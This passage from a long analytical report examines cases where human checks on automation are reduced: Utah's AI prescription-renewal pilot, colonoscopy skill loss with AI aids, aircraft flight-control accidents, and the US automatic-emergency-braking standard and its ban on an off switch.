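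In Doctronic's first results, which cover five months, the AI recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory test, for the other 65. Doctors considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious. The actual sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out.

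Another published figure is that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. This overstates the AI's performance, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had asked for more, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, in which the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. An outside organisation is now checking the data.

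High agreement can still hide a serious problem, because the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about a fainting spell, or the patient leaves out her kidney disease, the doctor has no reason to object. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and the later slides mention stricter requirements on records.

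The contract's other benchmarks mainly measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are and how quickly they get the renewal. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of, but it may never hear of a patient who bleeds months later and goes to a hospital. A few hundred reviewed cases would also be too few to reveal a rare fatal error. In spring the state reported no serious incidents and said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

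A patient harmed by the AI can still sue Doctronic. Utah has given up its own power to discipline the company, or the doctor whose name appears on the renewal, as long as they keep to the contract. But Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state has since had the terms and conditions changed to clarify liability.

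Doctronic promised in its proposal that its AI would match the quality of a doctor's care, and it did not have to show that the AI was better. It also argued that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Danish X-ray study and the Swedish trial likewise tested whether the AI was safe enough to use to save radiologists' time. In practice, the case for dropping a check has been that doctors are scarce and the AI is about as good, which is an easier standard to meet than the one in Emanuel's essay.

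### Refusals, laws and payment

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was accurate at the time, but it is a strange defence because the programme is designed to end that review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the design itself because human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

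The objections have had some effect. The state removed at least one drug from the list, and Nolla had to meet the board before its pilot began, so a doctor chosen by the board oversees its reviews. Doctronic has moved slowly. In October, nine months after the start, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The programme has so far only set out the conditions under which renewals could be given without a doctor's check.

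Elsewhere, the law often requires human involvement. Holland & Knight reports that about 40 US states have passed laws on how far clinicians may use AI in care. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. In California, only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny insurance coverage for a treatment as not medically necessary. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made by a machine alone, and a token human review does not exempt them. The AMA and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them.

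Payment rules also keep doctors involved. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays largely for clinicians' work on each patient, so it is poorly suited to software that can assess another patient at almost no cost. In July 2026, its managers proposed moving 21 services, including AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, to a separate payment category for medical software. That would remove an obstacle to using the software, but a fee for each use could also reward companies for running it as often as possible, whether or not patients get healthier.

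A more accurate AI would not remove these barriers, because it would not change who holds a medical licence or whom Medicare pays. A legislature would have to act first. Utah, however, needed only a contract and a decision not to enforce its rules, and it has already received about 40 more proposals for pilots.

### Skill loss among Polish endoscopists

A 2025 study from Poland gives a reason to doubt that doctors can take over when AI fails, which plans to remove routine review usually assume. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors at four centres performed colonoscopies without AI after the centres had introduced it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

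The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

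The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it compared two short periods in one country. The patients may have differed, or the season may have affected who came. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in about 25% of colonoscopies, which is below the rate before AI was introduced. Either the AI was not helping much, or something else about the patients or the work had changed. If something else changed, it probably also explains part of the fall in the detection rate without AI.

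Training may also matter. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI to doctors who had learned it conventionally. They report that the AI group did better when they later worked independently, but the study included only six doctors. The two results are compatible, because beginners may learn from the marks on the screen what to look for, while experienced doctors may stop searching as hard.

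If the Polish finding holds, a hospital should judge its fallback by how well doctors perform without AI after months of working with it, not by how well they did before. The colonoscopy doctors were still doing every examination themselves. A radiologist whose hospital lets software report the normal X-rays would get no practice at reading them, but would have to take over if the software failed. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, suggests that people regularly work without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. In colonoscopy, that would mean doing some examinations without the aid, which could leave those patients at greater risk of a missed growth.

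## Accidents that flight control automation caused

For decades, airlines have relied on pilots to take over when flight computers fail, just as hospitals that drop routine review rely on doctors when the AI fails. Accident investigators have worked out in detail what happened when the flight computers were wrong. A computer that can push the nose down to prevent a stall can also push it down when there is no stall, and it relies on only a few sensors to detect one.

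### Qantas 72 and the second spike

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why.

The A330 has three reference units, each of which sends speed, altitude, angle of attack and attitude to the flight control computers. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began sending brief wrong values, or spikes. It was probably putting the wrong labels on values, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive as an angle of attack. The unit marked these air data as valid, and the other two units worked normally.

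The computers compared the three measurements of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This removed nearly every spike, but it failed if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as that period ended. The computers then treated the false angle as real and commanded the nose down.

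The command lasted less than two seconds, which left the pilots almost no time to counter it. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and the dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less sharply. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The pilots could have stopped the fault by switching off the unit in the two minutes before the first dive, but they were dealing with a stream of mostly false warnings and had no procedure for doing so. Airbus issued one eight days after the accident, according to ATSB (2011), and revised it twice by early January, the second time after another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. It then rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second hold and to reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle of attack data are inconsistent or oscillate.

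Airbus had planned for a unit failing, but not for one sending frequent spikes marked as valid. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal this gap, and the unit's self-tests could not detect the fault. The same unit had malfunctioned this way on the same aircraft in 2006, without causing a dive.

The ATSB found that the design was within the certification rules, even though the failure injured 119 people on one flight. It classed the failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". The usual limit for hazardous failures is ten per 100 million flight hours, and the ATSB knew of only one such dive in 28 million hours, or about four per 100 million.

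### Lufthansa 1829 and the outvoted sensor

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao with 109 people on board. Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, describes the flight in its *Interim Report* (2015).

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56–7:57 | Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors freeze at about 4.5° during the climb |
| 8:03:52 | The co-pilot disengages the autopilot near 31,000 ft, and the nose drops although he pulls the stick up to three quarters of the way back |
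| About 45 s later | The captain takes over, with the aircraft descending at 4,000 ft per minute, and pulls fully back |
| 8:04:54 | The computers reject the third sensor, the only one still working |
| 8:05:20 | The aircraft is level at about 27,000 ft, with the stick held two thirds back |
| 8:36 | After advice from technicians on the ground, the crew switch off the unit for the third sensor, and nothing changes |
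| 8:59 | They switch off the unit for the second sensor, the protection stops and the autopilot works again |
| 9:49 | The aircraft lands safely |

Stall protection starts at a lower angle of attack as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At Mach 0.675 the threshold had fallen to 4.2°, below the 4.5° that the frozen sensors showed, so the protection lowered the nose to reduce the angle. The real angle fell, but the sensors still showed 4.5°, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The dive also sped up the aircraft, which lowered the threshold further.

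While the protection was active, the stick could command only angles of attack between the threshold and the maximum. To stop the nose dropping, the pilot had to command at least the 4.5° that the sensors showed. At Mach 0.675 the available range was 4.2° to 5.8°, so about a fifth of the stick's travel would have been enough, assuming the angle rises evenly with the stick. At Mach 0.79 the crew needed two thirds of the travel. At speeds where the maximum is below 4.5°, no stick position is enough. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), from the European Union's aviation regulator, describes this as the worst case, a dive that the pilot cannot stop even by pulling the stick fully back.

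Having three sensors protects against the failure of one, but if two freeze at nearly the same angle, the system rejects the correct reading from the third. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several redundant parts together. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors and found no defect that would explain the blockage.

Blocked sensors can also hide a real stall. In November 2008, the crew of an A320 near Perpignan, France, were checking how the aircraft behaved at low speed, as a lease agreement required. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

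The false dive was also a known danger by the time of the Lufthansa flight. In 2012, all the sensors on an A330 became blocked during a climb and triggered the same protection. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) named the conical plates on which the sensors were mounted as the suspected cause. An earlier directive had required airlines to fit similar plates to A320-family aircraft. EASA dropped that requirement and introduced an emergency procedure only for crews of aircraft with the plates. It told airlines to delete the procedure once they had replaced the plates.

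This addressed a defect in one part, but anything that froze two sensors in the same way could create the same danger. Two years later, the Lufthansa crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. Within five weeks, Airbus and EASA issued the procedure for the whole A320 family, and EASA later required airlines to replace the more vulnerable sensors. By 2018, airlines could delete the procedure for aircraft with suitable sensors and newer flight computer software, which suggests that Airbus had also corrected the logic.

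### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed the nose down, although Boeing had long argued that the pilot should have the last word. Under US rules, the control column must become harder to pull as an aircraft nears a stall. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and are mounted further forward. At high angles of attack they produce extra lift ahead of the wing, which makes the column too light to meet this requirement.

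Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like an older 737. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Unlike Airbus's envelope protection, MCAS did not limit what the pilot could command. But the stabiliser it moved can overpower the elevator, which the pilot controls with the column.

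The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS used only one of them on each flight. A single activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5°, about four times as much as in the original design. The pilots could reverse this with switches under their thumbs, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. On older 737s, pulling the column back stops the motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS because it had to work while the pilot was pulling.

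On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain reversed it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser motor with two switches and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals given to both crews.

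After the crash, the US aviation regulator told pilots to use those two switches. It also estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. The crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast and so far out of trim that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

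Boeing had foreseen a false activation but rated the danger as moderate because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without triggering the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

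Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and for longer elsewhere. The redesign changed the system's authority as well as its sensors.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS after November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, and the system stays off for the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repetition | Again and again while the reading stays high | Once for each approach to a stall |
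| Authority | Enough to overpower the pilots | Never more than the pilots can counter by pulling the column |
| Pilots' knowledge | Not in the manuals | In the manuals and in simulator training |

The limit on authority matters most if the other changes fail. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, as on the Lufthansa flight, comparing them would not help, but the pilots could still hold the nose up without first working out which system was pushing it down. The limit gives pilots the final authority they were already supposed to have under Boeing's design philosophy.

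### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air over the Gulf of Mexico pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 22 suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' text on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

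No sensor appears to have failed. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes a JetBlue fault report that attributes the dive to the second of the A320's two elevator and aileron computers. The BEA's preliminary note adds that the dive probably happened while control was switching from one computer to the other, a changeover meant to make a computer failure harmless.

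On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. According to its alert to airlines, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), software version L104 left the computers vulnerable to solar flares, and earlier versions did not. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft. The A320's load factor limit is meant to prevent this kind of damage, but it was designed to stop pilots from causing it.

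NTSB Reports describes the software design as a "possible contributing factor", and a copy from August 2026 lists the investigation as ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, also calls the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The solar explanation is therefore Airbus's own. It is plausible, since the ATSB called particle strikes an ongoing risk for airborne equipment in 2011. However, the ATSB could not establish whether a particle strike had triggered the Qantas fault.

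Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix. They could not carry passengers after 29 November until mechanics had replaced or reprogrammed the computers. In most cases, mechanics only had to undo a recent update, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counted about 550 affected aircraft in the United States and estimated that each would need three hours of work, for a total labour cost of $140,250.

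L104 was also a safety upgrade. Airbus's alert lists it as part of a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard". Like the conical plates of 2012, it was meant to improve the aircraft but appears to have introduced a new way to fail. A software mistake spreads quickly because every aircraft with the same version has the same fault. Airlines can also remove the fault quickly if a mild case comes first, as it did here.

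Evidently, either certification testing had covered radiation well enough for the older version, or its design happened to be more robust. Airbus's fix relied on that version's service record rather than on a new design. EASA's July directive also accepts later computers that Airbus has approved.

### Air France 447, when the protections dropped out

The worst Airbus accident of this kind happened because the protections stopped working. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed probes. The airspeed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law, a control mode without the usual protection against stalling.

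The probes cleared within about a minute. The aircraft was level and otherwise working, and it would probably have stayed safe if the pilots had held its attitude and thrust. Instead, the co-pilot pulled back, and the aircraft climbed at up to 6,900 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled near 38,000 feet. He kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

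The crew misread the aircraft partly because of what it showed them:

- The flight director, which displays the attitude the pilot should aim for, disappeared and came back several times. The recorder did not store its commands, so investigators had to reconstruct them. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reads the result as evidence that the co-pilot was following it.
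- The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, because the measured speed had become so low that the computers discarded the angle-of-attack data. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The correct action therefore switched the alarm on.
- The stabiliser moved automatically to match his nose-up commands, and the stick did not grow heavier, as a conventional column would have done.

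By the time Air France Flight 447 had fallen to 31,500 feet, its angle of attack was about 40°. The BEA's final report, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *AF 447 Thread No. 9*, found that keeping the stick back or neutral had made recovery "uncertain, even impossible".

A pilot used to pulling all the way back in normal law can cause a stall by doing the same in alternate law. It is uncertain whether this habit led the co-pilot to pull back, but it is an obvious risk of stall protection that nearly always works. In December 2014, an AirAsia A320 crashed in a similar way, killing 162 people. Its crew had cut the power to two flight computers to clear a recurring fault, then stalled the plane in alternate law.

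Airbus had foreseen the loss of airspeed data, so it gave the A330 an alternate law and a procedure for unreliable speed. It assumed that crews would recognise the problem and follow the procedure, but the BEA found that crews in earlier icing incidents had often not done so. Boeing made the same kind of assumption about MCAS. In both cases the engineers anticipated the fault, but the safety case failed when surprised pilots had to diagnose it.

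In response, regulators required airlines to replace the most vulnerable probes, and pilots now practise stalls and flying by hand at high altitude. According to the forum post *From the BEA preliminary report N°3*, the BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, because only a direct reading would let a crew quickly recognise a stall.

### Would an override have helped?

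Critics of hard limits can cite the Lufthansa flight, because a single switch for direct control, like the one on the Boeing 777, would have ended the problem in seconds. Even with advice from the ground, the crew took nearly an hour to find the right unit, and they guessed wrong once.

The other accidents support the critics less. The Qantas dive command lasted less than two seconds and the JetBlue dive four or five, so no pilot could have used a switch in time. The 737 MAX crews had switches that would have stopped MCAS. The crew that flew the day before the Lion Air crash used them in time, the crew that crashed never used them, and the Ethiopian crew used them too late. An override helps if the fault lasts longer than a few seconds and the crew can tell what is wrong. It also leaves the crew without protections, as on Air France 447, though a crew that used an override would know why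 the protections were gone.

A design avoids this trade-off if the crew does not have to diagnose the fault. After the 737 MAX redesign, pilots can counter the automation by pulling harder on the controls, and the updated A330's computers reject the faulty unit automatically. Neither change requires the crew to give up protection on a working aircraft.

### Setting the accidents against the benefits

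In the Qantas, Lufthansa and JetBlue incidents, automation wrongly pushed an Airbus's nose down, injuring at least 141 people in total but killing no one. The fatal accidents were those caused by MCAS, which was not envelope protection, and those in which the Airbus protections were missing or did not work.

Airbus's 91% figure for fatal loss-of-control accidents is based on accidents that happened, so it should already include those that automation caused or failed to prevent. Subtracting Air France 447 from the benefit of envelope protection described earlier would therefore count it twice. Also, not every death in alternate law counts against the protections, because a crew in an older airliner with iced probes would not have had them at all.

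The accidents that the protections prevent are harder to see because they don't appear in counts of fatal accidents. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that their speed was falling until the angle-of-attack protection activated. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records no injuries or damage. Without the protection, the flight might have ended in a fatal accident.

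The 737 MAX distorts the comparison in the other direction, in favor of fly-by-wire, because Airbus counts it in the older third generation. If third-generation aircraft made 100 million flights in the last decade, Airbus's rate of about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights would mean about six accidents, including the two MAX crashes. Without those two, the rate would fall to about 0.04.

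If fourth-generation aircraft also made 100 million flights, that lower rate would predict four fatal accidents, but there were none. The probability of having none by chance is about 2%, compared with about 0.2% at the original rate. The newer aircraft still have an advantage after the correction, but on these figures automation caused a third of the accidents in the comparison group.

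## False braking and the US rule against an off switch

Investigators could explain the Qantas and Lufthansa dives because airliners carry flight recorders and authorities look into serious incidents. A car that brakes hard for no reason leaves far less evidence. Any resulting crash looks like any other rear-end crash, and if the vehicle behind stops in time, probably nobody reports anything.

This lack of evidence is central to a dispute over Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking. The regulator, NHTSA, estimated how many lives the rule would save but had no figure for how many false activations it would add. Carmakers argue that NHTSA should have tried to find one.

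### What standard 127 requires

Congress ordered the rule in 2021. The final version, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), applies to new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg). These vehicles must:

- warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h
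- avoid all contact with the vehicle ahead or the pedestrian dummy in track tests, including pedestrian tests in the dark
- pass two tests for false activation, which the agency runs both with and without someone pressing the brake pedal
- detect their own malfunctions and show a warning light

The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Most new cars already had some form of automatic braking, so these figures cover only the improvement over existing systems.

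The agency expected carmakers to comply mainly with better software, at $282 million a year. Another $72 million would pay for a radar in the 5% of vehicles that needed a second sensor. The total cost is about $354 million a year. The benefits over the vehicles' lifetime are worth $6.2 to $7.6 billion, or about 17 to 21 times the cost, depending on how heavily the agency discounts future benefits.

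### Why carmakers expect more false braking

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and other carmakers, asked NHTSA in 2024 to reconsider the ban on contact. It argued that a car that must never touch the vehicle ahead has to predict a crash and brake earlier, so it will brake unnecessarily more often, and drivers behind it may not be able to stop. Toyota added that engineers can design a system to allow for bends and parked cars, but not to predict what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen pointed out that pedestrians may change course themselves to avoid a car.

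The Alliance's main figure came from a simulation of a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind another vehicle. A car 1.57 m wide would have about 0.35 s to recognise the pedestrian and start braking. If every tolerance in the test were at its least favourable value for the car, it would have only 0.15 s, which the Alliance said was too short for any system.

The agency checked the calculation and agreed that the test was harder than it had intended. The tolerances could put the obstructing vehicle 0.75 m from the side of the car instead of 1 m. Under the corrected rule, the obstructing vehicle must be at least 2.2 m from the car's intended path, which gives a car that narrow about 1.4 m of clearance. The pedestrian therefore comes into view earlier, and the 0.35 s figure no longer applies.

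The figure is also weak evidence about the driver behind. It measures how quickly the system must react to a real pedestrian, and a person who braked hard for the same pedestrian would surprise that driver just as much. Having to react quickly can still cause false braking, because the system has less time to filter out stray readings.

Volkswagen and Toyota wanted the tests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. That allowance would hardly change when the brakes come on. A car braking at 0.8 g stops from 10 km/h in about half a metre, so the system could start braking only half a metre later, which is 0.02 s at 100 km/h.

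Two other requirements probably matter more. A car has to avoid contact in every test run, although carmakers wanted a lower threshold, such as five runs out of seven. The Alliance estimated that changes in conditions such as temperature alter the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 m. To pass every run, engineers have to allow for this by making the car brake about 0.1 s earlier at 100 km/h.

The top test speed has a larger effect, because at 100 km/h the system has to brake about 0.9 s before it is too late for the driver to steer clear.

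### When false braking leads to a crash

Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the first brakes at 0.8 g for no reason. If the second driver needs 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, he hits the first car about 3.1 s after it began braking, at a closing speed of 42 km/h. If he had been two seconds behind, he would have stopped in time.

If the system instead releases the brakes after half a second, the first car loses only 14 km/h, and the second is still about 23 m behind when its driver's foot reaches the pedal. A useful record of false activations would therefore have to include how long the brakes stayed on as well as how often they came on.

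### NHTSA's answer

In November 2024, NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests. It said it had too little data to quantify how often false activations happen, and the carmakers had not supplied any. Its own tests had shown that existing systems sometimes brake falsely. For the cost-benefit analysis, it assumed that cars built to the new standard would brake falsely as often as existing cars, so false activations added nothing to the costs or the benefits.

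The agency admitted that without this assumption the estimated benefits would be smaller. But because the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, it thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. It called the carmakers' claims "largely speculative". It argued that the law requires a regulator to acknowledge uncertainty and explain its choice, not to eliminate the uncertainty. It had also left out some benefits it couldn't measure, such as preventing secondary crashes and traffic jams.

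This answer is weak because it assumes that the rate of false braking won't change. The agency expected the new systems to prevent more crashes than existing ones without braking falsely more often. That is possible if the systems get better at telling real dangers from harmless objects. However, the agency expected 95% of vehicles to comply using new software and their existing sensors, and one simple way to avoid more crashes with the same sensors is to brake sooner, which can also cause more false braking.

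The carmakers' position also has a weakness, because they are better placed than anyone to count false activations. Volkswagen used data from more than 12 million trips by its European cars to show how rarely drivers switched automatic braking off, but neither it nor the other petitioners supplied that count.

### How much harm would cancel the benefit

By the agency's figures, about 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000 in 2019. The rule should prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries, equal to about 20% of those deaths and 4% of those injuries. The uncounted harm would have to be roughly that large to cancel the rule's benefit.

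If crashes caused by false braking are as severe as the average rear-end crash, the rule would have to cause about 93,000 more of them a year to offset the injuries it prevents, or one for every 3,000 or so of the roughly 280 million light vehicles in the United States. It would have to cause about 440,000 more a year to offset the lives it saves. Either number would be a very large increase, so the agency is probably right that the rule does more good than harm overall.

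But this doesn't show that each requirement does. NHTSA calculated that allowing contact with pedestrians at up to 10 km/h would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries a year, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death. About 8,500 extra rear-end crashes would cause as many injuries. A harm far too small to outweigh the benefits of the whole rule could therefore outweigh the benefits of one requirement. In this case it probably doesn't, because allowing such contact would delay braking by only a few hundredths of a second, which is unlikely to prevent many false activations. Lowering the top speed in the tests would delay braking much more, and the ratio of 17 to 21 isn't enough to determine whether that would be better.

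The F-16's designers put doing no harm ahead of preventing collisions, but standard 127 leans towards preventing collisions. It allows no failures in the tests for real emergencies, while its two false-activation tests cover only a small share of the situations in which a car might brake wrongly. The agency conceded that these two tests were "certainly not comprehensive", but said it had chosen the situations it believed were most common.

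### The ban on an off switch

An off switch would let drivers protect themselves from a system that keeps braking when it shouldn't. Many existing cars have one, and parts suppliers told the agency that drivers use it where the system predictably reacts to the wrong object or structure. Standard 127 bans any control whose sole purpose is to turn automatic braking off.

NHTSA (2024) describes a wide split in the public comments on the ban. Several cities and safety groups supported it because switching the system off would reduce its benefits. Carmakers, suppliers and dealers listed situations in which automatic braking could be dangerous or useless, including off-road driving, car washes, racetracks and towing a trailer without brakes. The dealers' association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their automatic braking.

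The agency answered that nobody had shown a safety need for a dedicated switch. It rejected the idea that automatic braking is merely an "assist function" that the driver should be free to turn off. It accepted that false activations lead to complaints, but considered the activations an engineering problem for manufacturers to solve.

The ban has several exceptions:

- A control with another purpose may turn the braking off as a side effect. Examples are a towing mode and low-range four-wheel drive for slow off-road driving.
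- The system may turn itself off if it detects a fault or equipment that interferes with it, such as a snowplough, but it must show a warning light.
- Manufacturers may fit a switch for law enforcement, and owners of emergency vehicles may modify them.

Automatic braking has to come back on each time the driver restarts the car, except in low-range four-wheel drive. The exceptions also let a driver turn off automatic braking with the switch for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, if the manufacturer has linked the two systems. The carmakers complained that drivers who wanted only the braking off would lose stability control too. The agency replied that manufacturers decide whether to link them.

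European countries apply UN Regulation 152, which allows an off switch. The table compares its rules, as NHTSA describes them, with the American ones.

| | US standard 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the driver turn the system off in advance? | Not with a dedicated switch | Yes, with at least two deliberate actions |
| What happens at the next start? | The system comes back on, except in low-range four-wheel drive | The system comes back on |
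| Can the driver cancel the braking as it happens? | Usually, by steering or accelerating as the manufacturer allows | Yes, the regulation requires it |

The last row matters most for final authority. The American rule bans switching the system off before a drive, but it does not stop a driver from steering or accelerating out of a false activation. The UN regulation lets the driver both switch the system off and override it, which fits the Vienna Convention's rule that drivers must stay in control of their vehicles. An override is less useful than a switch to a driver who already knows that the system will react wrongly, because the driver must wait for the mistake, notice it and respond, and by then the car may have slowed sharply.

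Volkswagen's data suggest that allowing an off switch would reduce safety only slightly. Among more than 30,000 European cars, only 0.2% had the system switched off more than ten times, and drivers turned it off on fewer than 0.005% of trips. NHTSA replied that American roads and driving habits are different. That caution is fair, but even if Americans used the switch a hundred times as often, automatic braking would stay on for more than 99.5% of trips.

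The low figure also counts against the carmakers' argument, because drivers who often experienced false braking would presumably turn the system off more often. But the European cars did not have to meet the American standard, so the data can't show how drivers would react to systems that brake earlier.

When people turn a system off, that can also reveal a problem with it, as it did when F-16 pilots turned off the old ground warnings. Without an off switch in cars, regulators would have to rely more on complaints to find such problems.

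### Complaints, investigations and recalls

NHTSA relied mainly on its power to investigate defects and order recalls to deal with false braking in real traffic. It argued that false braking happens in such varied situations that investigators should judge each case on its facts, which a fixed test can't do. It had already opened several investigations into false braking, and manufacturers had recalled vehicles because unexpected braking raised the risk of a rear-end crash.

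The Alliance considered this unfair. It compared false braking to the injuries caused by early, powerful airbags, which the agency had reduced by changing the standard. The agency replied that those airbags had to inflate with dangerous force to meet the old standard, but no standard requires a car to brake without cause. It thought false braking was more like airbag inflators bursting because of poor engineering, for which a recall is the right remedy.

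The distinction holds if engineers can meet the standard without making false braking more common. Otherwise, recalls would penalise manufacturers for a side effect of complying. The agency maintained that the law requires manufacturers to remedy unreasonable risks, whatever their cause.

An investigation into Freightliner's Cascadia lorries shows that this method can be slow and incomplete. *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* (Schremmer, 2023) reports that the investigation covers about 250,000 lorries from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA had received 18 complaints of braking without a real obstacle, and some lorries had come to a complete stop in their lane. It had not reported any crashes caused by the braking when the investigation opened in May 2023.

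The investigation was still active three and a half years later, according to *NHTSA*, a November 2026 report in the trucking magazine Land Line. The report also mentions a recent recall by the lorry maker Paccar over automatic brakes. Standard 127 doesn't apply to heavy lorries, but their drivers describe the kind of mistake at issue in the dispute. Some said the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend had set off the brakes.

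The 18 complaints amount to one for every 14,000 lorries. This is only a minimum for the rate of false braking, because drivers must recognise the event as a fault and then report it. Drivers who are hit from behind, and the police who write the reports, may also blame the vehicle that hit them. The large PARTS study cannot show whether false braking causes these collisions, because its method assumes that automatic braking has no effect on how often a car is hit from behind.

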